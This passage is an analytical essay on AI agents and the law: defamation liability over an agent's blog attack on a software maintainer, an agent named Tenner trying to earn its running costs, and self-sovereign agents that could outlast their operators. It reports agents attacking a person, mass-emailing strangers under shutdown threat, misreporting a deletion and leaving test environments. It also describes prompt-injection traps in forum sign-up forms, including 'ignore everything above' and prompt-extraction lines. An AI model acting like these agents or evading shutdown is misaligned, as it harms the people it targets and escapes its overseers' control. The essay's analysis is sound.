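However, courts mostly handle reputational damage through defamation law, which is harder to satisfy. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists what a victim must show in the US: a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault, and damages. Calling a person insecure or prejudiced is usually an opinion. Shambaugh would have a better claim over the details the agent invented, if any of them hurt his reputation.

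The required degree of fault depends on whether the victim is a private individual or a public figure. According to The Daily Record (2025), publishing an unverified AI statement about a private individual could count as negligence. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Never having read the post would help the operator against a public figure's claim but hurt them against a private individual's. Shambaugh seems closer to a private individual, although a court might treat the maintainer of such widely used software as a public figure in a dispute about that software.

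OpenAI won the best-known US case on AI and defamation. Walters sued the company in Georgia after ChatGPT gave a journalist a made-up accusation against him. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives the court's three reasons for rejecting the claim in May 2025: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not show damages. The first reason would hardly help Rathbun's operator, because the agent addressed the general public and persuaded some readers. The third might help, because Shambaugh believes his quick public reply limited the harm.

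Canadian law is tougher on the person behind an agent, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness or intent. The law firm Bennett Jones writes in *When AI Speaks for Itself* that a court there could hold users liable for helping an agent defame someone if they gave it certain roles and goals or left out safeguards.

California also limits this kind of defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

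If the operator says "I did not tell it to", AB 316 rules out the argument that they are not responsible because the agent acted by itself. They could still argue that they could not have foreseen what happened, and Shambaugh would have to prove the rest of his case. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and it would matter here only if California law applied, which is hard to know without knowing where the operator lives. If it did apply, the 75% against 20% question of whether the agent acted alone would be less important, because a court would look at the operator's care either way.

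### Is there a gap in the law?

Some scholars argue that existing law has nobody suitable to blame. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), from a German research institute, applies an older philosophical idea, the responsibility gap, to this case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent cannot be responsible, because it is not a legal person.
2. The operator did not choose the words of the post or know about them.
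3. The model's provider and the framework's authors built general tools and did not choose the words either.
4. The more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is to trace what it wrote to any human decision.
5. So the victim may have no effective remedy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is unclear whether current liability rules suit harms that involve developers, application builders, deployers and users at once.

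The first four steps are mostly right, but the fifth follows only if responsibility requires someone to have chosen the words. HIIG itself distinguishes responsibility for content from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful content, and suggests that the second may fit such cases better. Negligence law has long worked that way. An employer who leaves a dangerous machine unguarded is liable when it injures a worker, even though nobody chose to injure that worker.

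Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also believes existing law can deal with agents, and uses this incident as one of four examples. In another, a man asked an agent to get him meetings or a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to pursue it, and the user is generally not liable for methods they did not control. Liability would instead move towards whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such commitments without asking.

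Under the contractor comparison, an operator could reduce their liability by supervising less. The comparison also leaves out that the victim can sue the contractor, which helps make the contractor rule tolerable. Yao partly avoids this problem in Rathbun's case by making the operator's liability depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. By that test, "you respond, dont ask me" counts heavily against the operator.

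Yao would also require developers to build in protections, including approval before high-risk actions and records that nobody can secretly alter. If the records were missing, a court could draw an unfavorable conclusion about whoever controlled them. Such records would have helped Shambaugh, who had to work from apostrophes and GitHub timestamps.

Ordinary duties of supervision therefore seem adequate for deciding whether Rathbun's operator was at fault, but they don't help anyone find the operator. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, where readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations and an identifiable reporter apologised. He found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. In the US he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub or another company to hand over account details, but that takes a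 lot of effort for a blog post. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that liability can work when a company stands behind an agent. It does not cover agents with no owner, and a victim is nearly as badly off when the owner exists but can't be found.

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Open-source projects have been slow to adopt their own rules for agents. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the policies of six projects and found that only matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, explicitly covered autonomous agents. The other four made "the contributor" responsible but did not address cases with no human contributor. Two days after the attack, someone proposed fixing this gap in the rules of SymPy, a mathematics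 library, but by May its maintainers had closed the proposal without adopting it.

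## Tenner, an agent with a server, a wallet and no borrowed identity

MJ Rathbun's operator hid from the people the agent dealt with but gave it accounts to use. In August 2026, an unnamed operator left another agent, Tenner, to get its own accounts. Tenner reported that it had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, so it had to approach each service as itself, whereas Perplexity's Assistant accesses shops as the customer and Luna pays with Andon Labs' card.

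### Twenty-four hours to reach $10

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), published an email in which Tenner describes the experiment. It calls itself an autonomous instance of Claude, with full control of its server and a metered budget for using the model. The $4.75 was on the Base blockchain and was meant for transaction fees. The operator had set three rules:

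- Do not borrow the operator's identity.
- Do not forge documents or defeat identity verification.
- Never claim to be human if someone sincerely asks.

The email covers twenty hours of the attempt and doesn't mention a sale. It links to a public ledger and a list of the services Tenner tried, with the obstacle it met at each.

Tenner also tried a market where AI agents do tasks for pay. The market asked for no identification and accepted a key that Tenner had generated half a minute earlier for Solana, another blockchain. Tenner then checked the accounts that held the reward money and found about half of what the market advertised. The only task that would have paid out in time had a prize pot of $10.50 but required a stake of $13.27, almost three times what the wallet held.

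Better access might not have been enough, because an agent can get into a marketplace and still have nothing that people want. Colony-0's *I'm an AI Agent That Tried to Earn $100 in Bitcoin* describes a similar attempt. After 120 hours of work, that agent had built 37 software tools, sold one, and earned $1.85. It complained of the same kinds of barriers as Tenner, but it mainly concluded that it should have looked for a buyer before building anything.

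### Who wrote the record

Almost everything known about the experiment comes from Tenner, and agents often report their own work wrongly, as Ash did when it said it had deleted a secret. Tenner publishes a list of its errors and two corrections. Outsiders can check parts of the record, since payments on Base are public and Tenner names the services that refused it. They can't check the three rules, the deadline, or whether a person helped.

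One of Schneier's readers suspected an "internet weirdo" of pretending to be an autonomous agent, perhaps for a cryptocurrency scam. Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that this email and a second one both read like AI writing. The style is poor evidence either way, because a person can have a model write an email and then send it by hand. The same doubt applies to Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, but in Tenner's case no operator has come forward.

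Doubt about whether a person helped Tenner, or posed as it, matters less for understanding what keeps agents out, because a filter that rejects connections from data centres does so whether a model or a prankster is using the server. The doubt matters much more for Tenner's claim that it set up its own mail server and chose whom to write to.

The email is also carelessly written in places. According to one line, Hacker News refused Tenner's network address outright, but according to the next, the site let Tenner register.

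### Five checks and what they measure

**CAPTCHAs** stopped Tenner at four Mastodon servers, most of the Lemmy servers it tried, the newsletter platform Substack, and two services that provide internet names. (Mastodon and Lemmy are free programs for running social networks, roughly like Twitter and Reddit, on independent servers.) A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor behaves the way its designers expect a person to. It may set a puzzle, score signals in the background, or both.

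Software has become much better at the visible puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. Humans solved 93.3% and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. In October 2026, Schneier reproduced the abstract of a paper on a system that reached 85.4% across 16 types. The puzzles were different, so the gap between 40.0% and 85.4% is only a rough guide to progress.

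These rates don't measure how often an agent could open an account. Colony-0 says it built CAPTCHA solvers, but it also reports that CAPTCHAs kept it off GitHub, Twitter, Reddit and LinkedIn. It is unclear from Tenner's email whether the agent tried the puzzles and failed or declined to try. Ticking a box marked "I am human" would have come very close to breaking Tenner's third rule.

**Address reputation** is what is known about the network address a connection comes from. Security companies record which addresses have sent spam or attacks, and which blocks of addresses belong to data centres, where many automated programs run and few people browse the web. GitHub turned Tenner away for having such an address. The check is based on the past behaviour of an address and its neighbours, so a new user of an address can be penalised for what an earlier one did.

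Hacker News seems to have let Tenner join and then shadowbanned it, hiding its posts from everyone else without telling it. Tenner's profile page loaded normally, but its list of submissions was empty for anyone not logged in. Shadowbans waste spammers' time, but they could also mislead an honest agent into continuing to post and telling its operator that all was well. Tenner found out by looking at its page from outside the account, a check that Ash never made on its deleted email.

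The large Lemmy server lemmy.world deleted one of Tenner's posts and logged the reason as "account age is under 7 days". An agent with only 24 hours to run could never have met that requirement. A waiting period slows spam and gives moderators time to notice bad accounts. But it measures only time since registration, so it applies equally to a human newcomer with a good question.

**Settlement time** is the delay between a customer's payment and the moment the seller can use the money. Payment companies hold funds back in case the buyer disputes the charge or the card turns out to be stolen. Tenner puts the delay at two days for Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr, twice the length of its experiment, so even the money from an immediate sale would have arrived after the experiment ended. Cryptocurrency payments arrive far sooner, but the seller has to find a buyer who wants to pay that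 way, and the study of x402 payments found very little real trade.

**Limited computing resources** kept Tenner off Reddit. Reddit's server sends a nearly empty page along with a program that builds the sign-up form inside the visitor's browser, so software that only downloads the page finds no form. A full browser would find it but needs far more memory, and Tenner says it could not fit one into its 2 gigabytes "beside a model context". That explanation is a little odd, because Claude runs on its provider's machines and the text of a conversation takes up hardly any room on the agent's own server, though the agent's other software needs some. Whatever the exact cause, getting past this obstacle depends on how much computing power and memory a visitor can use for each attempt, and Reddit may not have intended it as a check.

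### Why nobody asked for a passport

Tenner wrote to Schneier, "Identity verification blocked me zero times in twenty hours." It presents this as its main result, and as a finding more about security than about AI.

Formal identity verification means checking a customer's claims against a passport, bank record or similar document. Laws against money laundering require payment companies to do it. Each verification costs money and deters some honest customers, so many businesses delay it, often until someone wants to withdraw funds. The automatic checks come first because they cost almost nothing per visitor. Tenner failed them, so no company had a reason to ask for its documents.

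The result is real but narrower than Tenner makes it sound. It doesn't show that an agent can do without an identity, because the deadline came before Tenner reached identity verification. If Tenner had had a month and made a sale, the waiting period at lemmy.world would have run out and the payment would have settled. The payment company would then have asked whom it was paying, and Tenner's second rule would have required it to stop there.

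The simple checks also partly substitute for checking identity. Someone with a settled life tends to have an old account and a home internet connection with a clean record, which a newly started program lacks. Services use these signs to guess whether someone accountable is involved without finding out who.

Some companies have begun to accept agents that act on behalf of a person. Cloudflare allows an agent to open an account, start a paid subscription and register a domain for its user, under a protocol it designed with the payment company Stripe. The user pays the bill and has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service, but no other human step is needed. Tenner's first rule prevented it from using this option.

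### Receiving email but not reliably sending it

Tenner gave itself a working email address without buying a domain, showing a card or owning a phone. To deliver an email, the sender's server looks up the name after the @ sign, finds a network address, and sends the message there. A free public service supplies a name for any network address, and the email standard allows delivery to a machine that has only such a name. None of the companies involved has to vet the recipient.

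When Tenner sends a message, the receiving server decides whether to deliver it. Spam would annoy the server's users, so it examines the sender, partly by checking the domain name. AgentMail, a company that provides email for agents, explains that two standards called SPF and DKIM let the receiving server confirm that the sending server is authorised to use the domain in the "From" line. A third, DMARC, ties the result to the domain owner's published policy, which can be to reject messages that fail. These standards catch forged senders, but they don't establish that a sender is human or that a message is worth reading.

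Many servers also look up the network address in reverse to find the name that belongs to it. Only the owner of the address block, in this case the hosting company or its supplier, can publish that record, so Tenner's complete control of its machine did not let it create one. One of its seven outgoing messages went to a domain hosted by a small company, NearlyFreeSpeech, whose server refused it with an error that it could not find Tenner's hostname.

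The receiving servers, including those of Google and Proton Mail, accepted the other six, according to the email to Schneier. Google's published rules require senders to have a valid reverse record, so a refusal would have been less surprising, though large providers don't always enforce every rule. A server can also accept a message and then file it as spam, and the sender may never know.

Tenner concludes that its ability to send mail depends on "large-provider leniency, and nothing else", but seven messages are too few to support that. The contrast between a strict small host and a lenient large one is based on a single refusal. The sender of the second email to Schneier also reports the opposite, that its own server could not deliver to most providers.

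### Should a bot that declares itself get different treatment?

Tenner states that it is an AI in the first line of everything it posts. It complains to Schneier that this makes no difference, since filters refuse bots whether or not they declare themselves. Tenner thinks designers built these systems "as though concealment were the only case". Declaring itself doesn't get an agent past the filter, and a moderator who reads the declaration may delete the post, so an operator who mainly wants access has a reason to make the agent pass for a person.

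Tenner overstates the problem when it adds that there is no channel for a bot to be labelled as one. Mastodon and Lemmy let users mark an account as automated, and Wikipedia has for many years approved bots for routine edits, provided a human editor is responsible for each one. Tenner is right on the narrower point about sign-up, because a user can apply the label on Mastodon or Lemmy only after passing the CAPTCHA and registering.

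Many communities do not want bots, however polite. If a forum exists for people to talk to one another, its filter is working correctly when it blocks an honest bot. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned it from contributing. In one, it protested that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Even when sources are good, the volunteers have to decide how much machine-written text they are willing to check.

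Few people do that work. In *Forums that forbid AI content*, a discussion among people who run online forums, one moderator says new members were posting long, over-structured topics that read more like a thesis than conversation. Moderating them took up a small team's time, and some of the members became argumentative. The moderator now has an AI agent screen new members' topics for signs of AI writing. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, whose forum received plausible account applications from language models that then posted links to market research reports. If he wrongly rejects an applicant, a real person loses their connection to a niche community.

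An agent can also do harm while being open about what it is. Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, recalls an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent ran a business selling novelty mugs. Threatened with termination unless it made a sale, the agent sent unsolicited emails to about 200 recipients. Tenner also had a deadline and a sales target, and it also wrote to a stranger, Schneier, but it asked him for nothing.

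Other readers proposed a toll, such as a tiny payment or a small computation for each visit. That might suit a site that objects to bots mainly because of the cost of serving them. Companies that sell things have a further reason to find an arrangement with agents. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Zhen and Hamilton (2025) describe agents as both a convenience for Google's business customers and a new route for fraud. A toll would not help Kingsbury, who is short of time and wants human members.

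I think a community is entitled to refuse all bots, and Tenner has no claim to an account on Hacker News. But if a community refuses honest and hidden bots alike, the ones that remain will mostly be those whose operators chose to hide them. A service could keep its ban but treat bots that declare themselves differently, for example by pointing them to a read-only feed or an application process for automated accounts. It would need a way to tell one operator's agent from another's, and the signed requests that identify companies such as OpenAI would not do that for a lone agent on a rented server.

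### Traps in sign-up forms

Below Tenner's email, Schneier published a second one, which describes a survey of website operators who have begun to set traps for language models. Its details suggest that Tenner did not write it.

| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Name given | Tenner | agentatwork.xyz |
| Web address | A free name based on the server's network address | A domain of its own |
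| GitHub | Refused the agent | Hosts the agent's survey tool |
| How the message travelled | From the agent's own mail server | Through another provider's relay |

They are most likely two agents. One operator could have run both, or Tenner could have got a domain and a GitHub account after its 24 hours, but nothing in either email suggests that.

The second agent studied Lemmy, where many servers require newcomers to write a short application. Anyone can read the questions without logging in. The agent contacted 497 servers. Of these, 477 responded, and 257 of those require an application. Eight of the 257, or 3.1%, had put an instruction meant for a machine into the form.

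The application form for lemmy.ml ends with an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and type the answer to a simple sum. A person takes this as a joke or a warning and carries on, but a model that follows it submits a number, and the moderators can discard the application. Other servers do the same in Polish, French or Swedish. One server, which has a single user, uses its form to try to make the model reveal its own instructions.

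Another form looks ordinary but contains an instruction for the applicant to name a particular interest, written in 59 characters that computers can read but screens do not display. No person would see the instruction, so an application that follows it almost certainly passed through a model. The agent withheld the server's name on the grounds that publishing it would make the trap useless.

This is prompt injection, the same weakness that let outsiders plant false memories in OpenClaw agents, but here a website owner uses it to keep agents out. The trap tests whether whoever filled in the form treated a piece of text as an order, which is a fairly direct sign of a language model. It may also catch a person who asked a chatbot to polish their application, perhaps because they were unsure of their English.

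The survey also found that 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users belong to a server with a trap. This makes the practice sound more common than it is, because 58,455 of those users are on Lemmy.ml and the other seven servers have fewer than 9,000 between them. Only three of the eight traps ask for something that a simple program could check, so moderators have to judge the other five.

The agent's account deserves the same caution as Tenner's, but the agent has published its tool and most of its data, so anyone can repeat the count. It says it did not apply to any of the servers, because pretending that the question was aimed at it "is the exact behaviour the question exists to catch".

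It also predicts that the traps will work only against naive models. Developers are trying to make agents ignore such orders, and as they succeed, agents become safer to trust with an inbox but harder for a small forum to catch.

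## Self-sovereign agents: software that pays for its own running

Tenner had its own wallet, but somebody else paid for its model. Whoever pays for an agent's model can end the experiment by stopping payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers what would change if an agent could pay its own bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues think such agents could exist soon and want governments to think about them before they do.

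### What would make an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that needs no continuing human participation. It must have four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without anyone overseeing it as it works.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and manages enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
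- **Persistence:** it can continue across different machines, so no single company can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

An agent acquires these properties over four levels. At level 1 it can use tools and work through long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. At level 2 it controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. Level 3 adds persistence. At level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo those that make things worse.

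Luna, MJ Rathbun and Tenner are all at level 1. Tenner has a wallet, but a wallet doesn't make an agent self-funding unless enough money comes in to cover its running costs.

A self-sovereign agent would pay its own bills and keep running if its operator disappeared. An agent that nobody watches may still depend on its operator. MJ Rathbun's operator rarely looked at what the agent was doing but still supplied the machine and the access to models, so if that operator had disappeared, the agent would have stopped once a bill went unpaid.

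Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents whose developer sets the main goal, such as surviving or earning money, so the word "sovereign" is slightly misleading. The agent can change how it pursues that goal but cannot replace it. They also assume that the model is not conscious and continues to follow instructions. Such an agent would keep following its developer's original instruction even when nobody is left to withdraw it.

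### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets this condition over some period, such as a day or a week:

`E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry`

E[R] is expected revenue, the average the agent would earn over good and bad outcomes. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting a server, paying transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts also use the model and the tools, so each call should be counted only once.

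By Tenner's own figures, its model charges came to $92.43 on one day. The day before, it had received a $10 gift, enough to cover about 11% of that bill.

About 69% of the charges, or $64, were for storing and rereading Tenner's own context. This cost grows quickly because the model rereads the record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model will have read about 5 million tokens in total after a hundred steps, though only 100,000 of them were new. Ten times as many steps would mean about a hundred times as much reading, unless the framework shortens the record. Providers often charge less for rereading stored text, but the total can still be large. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) summarises research on coding agents that also found that most of the cost came from what the model reads, not what it writes.

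Tenner's full costs were higher than $92.43, because it also needed a server and its wallet had to cover transaction fees. A gift doesn't count as revenue in the formula, because nobody bought anything and the giver may never send more. A single day's spending is also a poor estimate of the average, since that day may have been unusually expensive. Even if Tenner had reached its original target, the $5.25 it had to gain would have paid for only about 80 minutes of model use at that day's rate.

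If Tenner earned $10 a day, it would have to cut its model costs by almost 90% before it could start paying for the server. Shortening its context would reduce the cost of rereading, but even if rereading were free, the remaining $29 a day would be nearly three times its income. A cheaper model would help more. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, which its maker says costs about $1 an hour to run. A full day would cost $24, so Tenner could run it for ten hours a day and have nothing left for the server. To keep using its existing model in the same way, Tenner would need to earn around $100 a day.

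### What agents can earn

The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures whether agents can do paid freelance work. It has 240 projects from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was $632.60. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

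The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. The table gives the rates and spending limits from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). The last column multiplies each rate by the average price to estimate what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid only for work that passed.

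| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Expected pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |

The agents did not use up the limit on most projects, so by this estimate some of them might already break even. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July. But the estimate is generous. A few expensive projects raise the average price, and at the median price of $200, Fable 5's expected earnings would be only $32 per attempt. The agents also didn't have to find a client, win the job or wait for payment, and the test excludes work that involves dealing with clients directly. A freelancer whose clients rejected five out of six projects would soon have trouble getting more work.

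An agent could improve its chances by taking only jobs it does well. In the first round of testing, successes were concentrated in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But the agent also has to recognise when its work is bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that could open and inspect the project files. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

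Qu and colleagues cited this test in their March version among the evidence that agents can cover their running costs on a range of tasks, but in their April version they cited its 2.5% success rate as a sign that agents struggle to produce economic value. Scores were much higher in July, but Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that an agent could do a whole job.

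Agents that have tried to earn their running costs have worse records. One team started a software company with eleven agents and a human who set the direction but did none of the work. *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* reports that after a month the agents had completed 1,507 tasks and the company had earned about $4 for every $100 it spent on computing. The team decided that its problem was reaching customers, not building products. Colony-0 concluded much the same.

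An agent that blogs as samiopenlife spent $2,370 over 79 days, about $30 a day, and earned $50. It reported that all five of its ways of earning money had failed within the first 40 days. On one platform, clients rejected every bid.

Other reports give larger earnings but usually omit the costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, enough to cover two days of Tenner's model charges. Anthropic published a message in which the AI "CEO" of its office shop praised the shopkeeping agent for $408.75 in revenue, about twice the target. That figure is before expenses, and the customers were Anthropic staff.

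These records are too few to show what a typical agent earns. They may also understate earnings, since anyone with a profitable agent has a reason to keep quiet about how it works.

### Truth Terminal's $50,000

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with a fortune, got its money from admirers. It is a chatbot that posts on X, created by Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a research grant with no conditions. That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on one of the bot's running jokes, and people sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, the price rose sharply, and the bot's holdings grew to more than a million dollars.

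Humans were involved throughout. Ayrey trained the model, set up its accounts, reviewed its posts and controlled the wallet. He could switch the bot off, and X could close its account. Andreessen chose to make the grant, and speculators drove up the price of a coin that the bot had not issued. Ayrey has set up a non-profit organisation to look after the bot's assets, and hopes the law will one day let the bot own them. For now, the legal rights belong to people and to organisations that people run.

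Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial self-sovereign agent, and note that most such projects depend on income from novelty coins. The break-even formula also leaves out savings, such as the $50,000 grant, which would pay for about 18 months of model use at Tenner's daily rate. An agent with a rich enough donor could therefore run for a long time without ever earning enough to cover its costs.

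### Manfred and its company

JBizNews reports that ClawBank, which provides financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, without being directly instructed to. Manfred was also said to have obtained an employer identification number from the US tax authority, a bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, da Costa quotes a post from the agent's X account ("I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent.") but treats the claims about the company and accounts as unconfirmed.

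A registration doesn't set a legal precedent, because an office that accepts a form has not ruled that an AI may own a company. Somebody also had to supply a human name. The tax authority's application requires a "responsible party", who must be a living person unless the applicant is a government body, and banks generally have to identify the people behind a company. Claw Times reports that nobody told Manfred what to do at any step, but also that a human co-signs the initial filing.

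Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes how a rival service sets up a company for an agent. The agent answers four questions, one of them about its human owner, and the service verifies that person's identity. About 15 minutes later, the company is formed and has a bank account. The operator's company wholly owns the new one and can wind it up at any time.

Aineko LLC can hold property and sign contracts, as any company can, but Manfred can't own it because an AI is not a legal person. The owner is whoever the company's papers name as its member. ClawBank runs the software and could turn Manfred off. The bank holding the account could also freeze it, but could not freeze the wallet.

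"Without any direct instruction" probably means that Manfred worked out the steps for itself, which is believable for a few online forms. Somebody may still have wanted the result. ClawBank announced on the same day that agents using its services could now form companies, so Manfred was also an advertisement. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, was more specific about his instructions for a later demonstration, in which two agents agreed a contract for a logo. He told Unchained that it was not scripted and that he had given them a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose to trade a logo.

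### How near such agents are

Qu and colleagues' main argument is that the parts of a self-sovereign agent already exist. A wallet needs no identity check, some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, and agents can do some paid work and revise their own code. Costs are falling as abilities improve. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left the companies' test environments.

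Some people also have a motive to build self-sovereign agents. Websites suspend accounts and change their rules, so a developer who wants steady profits might prefer an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform. Others might release one as an experiment, as Bitcoin's creator did with Bitcoin. Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but do not accept that these measures can prevent them entirely.

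That is a good argument that somebody will try. It's a weaker argument that the agent will survive, because survival depends on what it can earn. Qu and colleagues themselves list identity checks, manipulation and changing markets among the obstacles.

An agent that earns a steady income will eventually face the identity checks that Tenner never reached. It could avoid them by dealing only in cryptocurrency, but it would lose most of its potential customers.

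Manipulation is more dangerous for an agent with money and no operator. An attacker who tricks OpenClaw may obtain an email, but a self-sovereign agent could lose everything it needs to keep running, with nobody there to notice or add money to its wallet.

Markets also change, so a task that pays well in March may pay nothing by June, as samiopenlife found with its five sources of income. An agent has to work out whether a bad week is due to chance or a sign that it should try something else. If it changes its strategy after every bad week, it may discard one that worked.

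Competition makes it harder for a self-sovereign agent to cover its running costs. If a model can do a job at a profit, anyone with access to that model can offer the same job, and the price will fall towards the cost of running the model. Most competitors will have a bank account, a verified identity and a human to sort out problems. The agent's one advantage is that it has no human to pay. That might be enough for some simple work where nobody asks who did it, but such work tends to pay little.

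The formula also counts money from any source. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to keep its revenue up might find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They expect safety training to make this less likely, but not to rule it out.

Finally, a person who launches an agent remains answerable for doing so. Qu and colleagues reply that liability deters only people whom a court can identify, and that an agent may keep running after its developer has lost control. They are right about anonymous launchers, as MJ Rathbun's victim discovered. But a developer who walks away still has a duty of care, and deliberately removing every means of stopping an agent would make the developer look more careless in court. Companies with a reputation and assets to lose therefore have a strong reason not to build such an agent.

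On present evidence, it seems quite possible that an agent will soon cover its own costs for a few weeks, especially with a cheap model and a lucky choice of work. Doing so for years, through price changes and attacks and without human help, would be much harder, and none of the agents described here has come close.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, whether or not they have feelings. The debate about agents is mostly about this practical legal status.

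Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue for giving agents a legal form. John Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents can already trade with little human involvement, and a ban would not stop them.
2. An agent with no legal form gives an injured person no clear target.
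3. A registered entity can hold money, keep records and answer a lawsuit.
4. If the US doesn't offer such a form, the activity will move abroad or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

The proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC) would have an agent as its manager and a single owner, either a person or another company. The owner would have to give it enough capital but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. The AIC would have to keep a log and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee would decide which companies to admit to the programme, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months.

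The company would have the legal rights, and a human or another company would own it, so the agent itself would not become a legal person. This would still be a large change for Delaware. Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier said an agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the opposing case in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They argued that people would use artificial legal persons to escape their own liability, and that a victim would gain little from winning a lawsuit against an entity with no assets. Qu and colleagues also worry that people would use an agent's legal status to avoid liability. They suggest a limited status that would let a court fine an agent, seize its funds or require it to carry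 insurance, while the people who enabled it or profited from it remain liable for the rest.

The disagreement is about whether legal status gives victims a party to sue in addition to the operator or in place of the operator. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 in capital causes $500,000 in losses. If a court finds that $50,000 was adequate for its business, the victims share that sum and cannot claim the owner's other assets. Without the AIC, they might have recovered more from the operator. The AIC helps them only if its capital or insurance is large enough, or if they could not have found the operator anyway. But an operator who wants to stay hidden, like MJ Rathbun's, would not apply to a state committee.

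Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's fourth step is therefore the weakest. An AIC might attract cautious companies that would otherwise stay out of the business, but it offers little to anyone who has chosen anonymity. The framework also excludes self-sovereign agents, because every AIC needs an owner. Nay has a commercial interest in the framework, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the plan. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by 19 November. The draft bill would exempt many of the records that AICs submit to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders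 might be unable to check whether the companies had enough capital to compensate the people they harmed.
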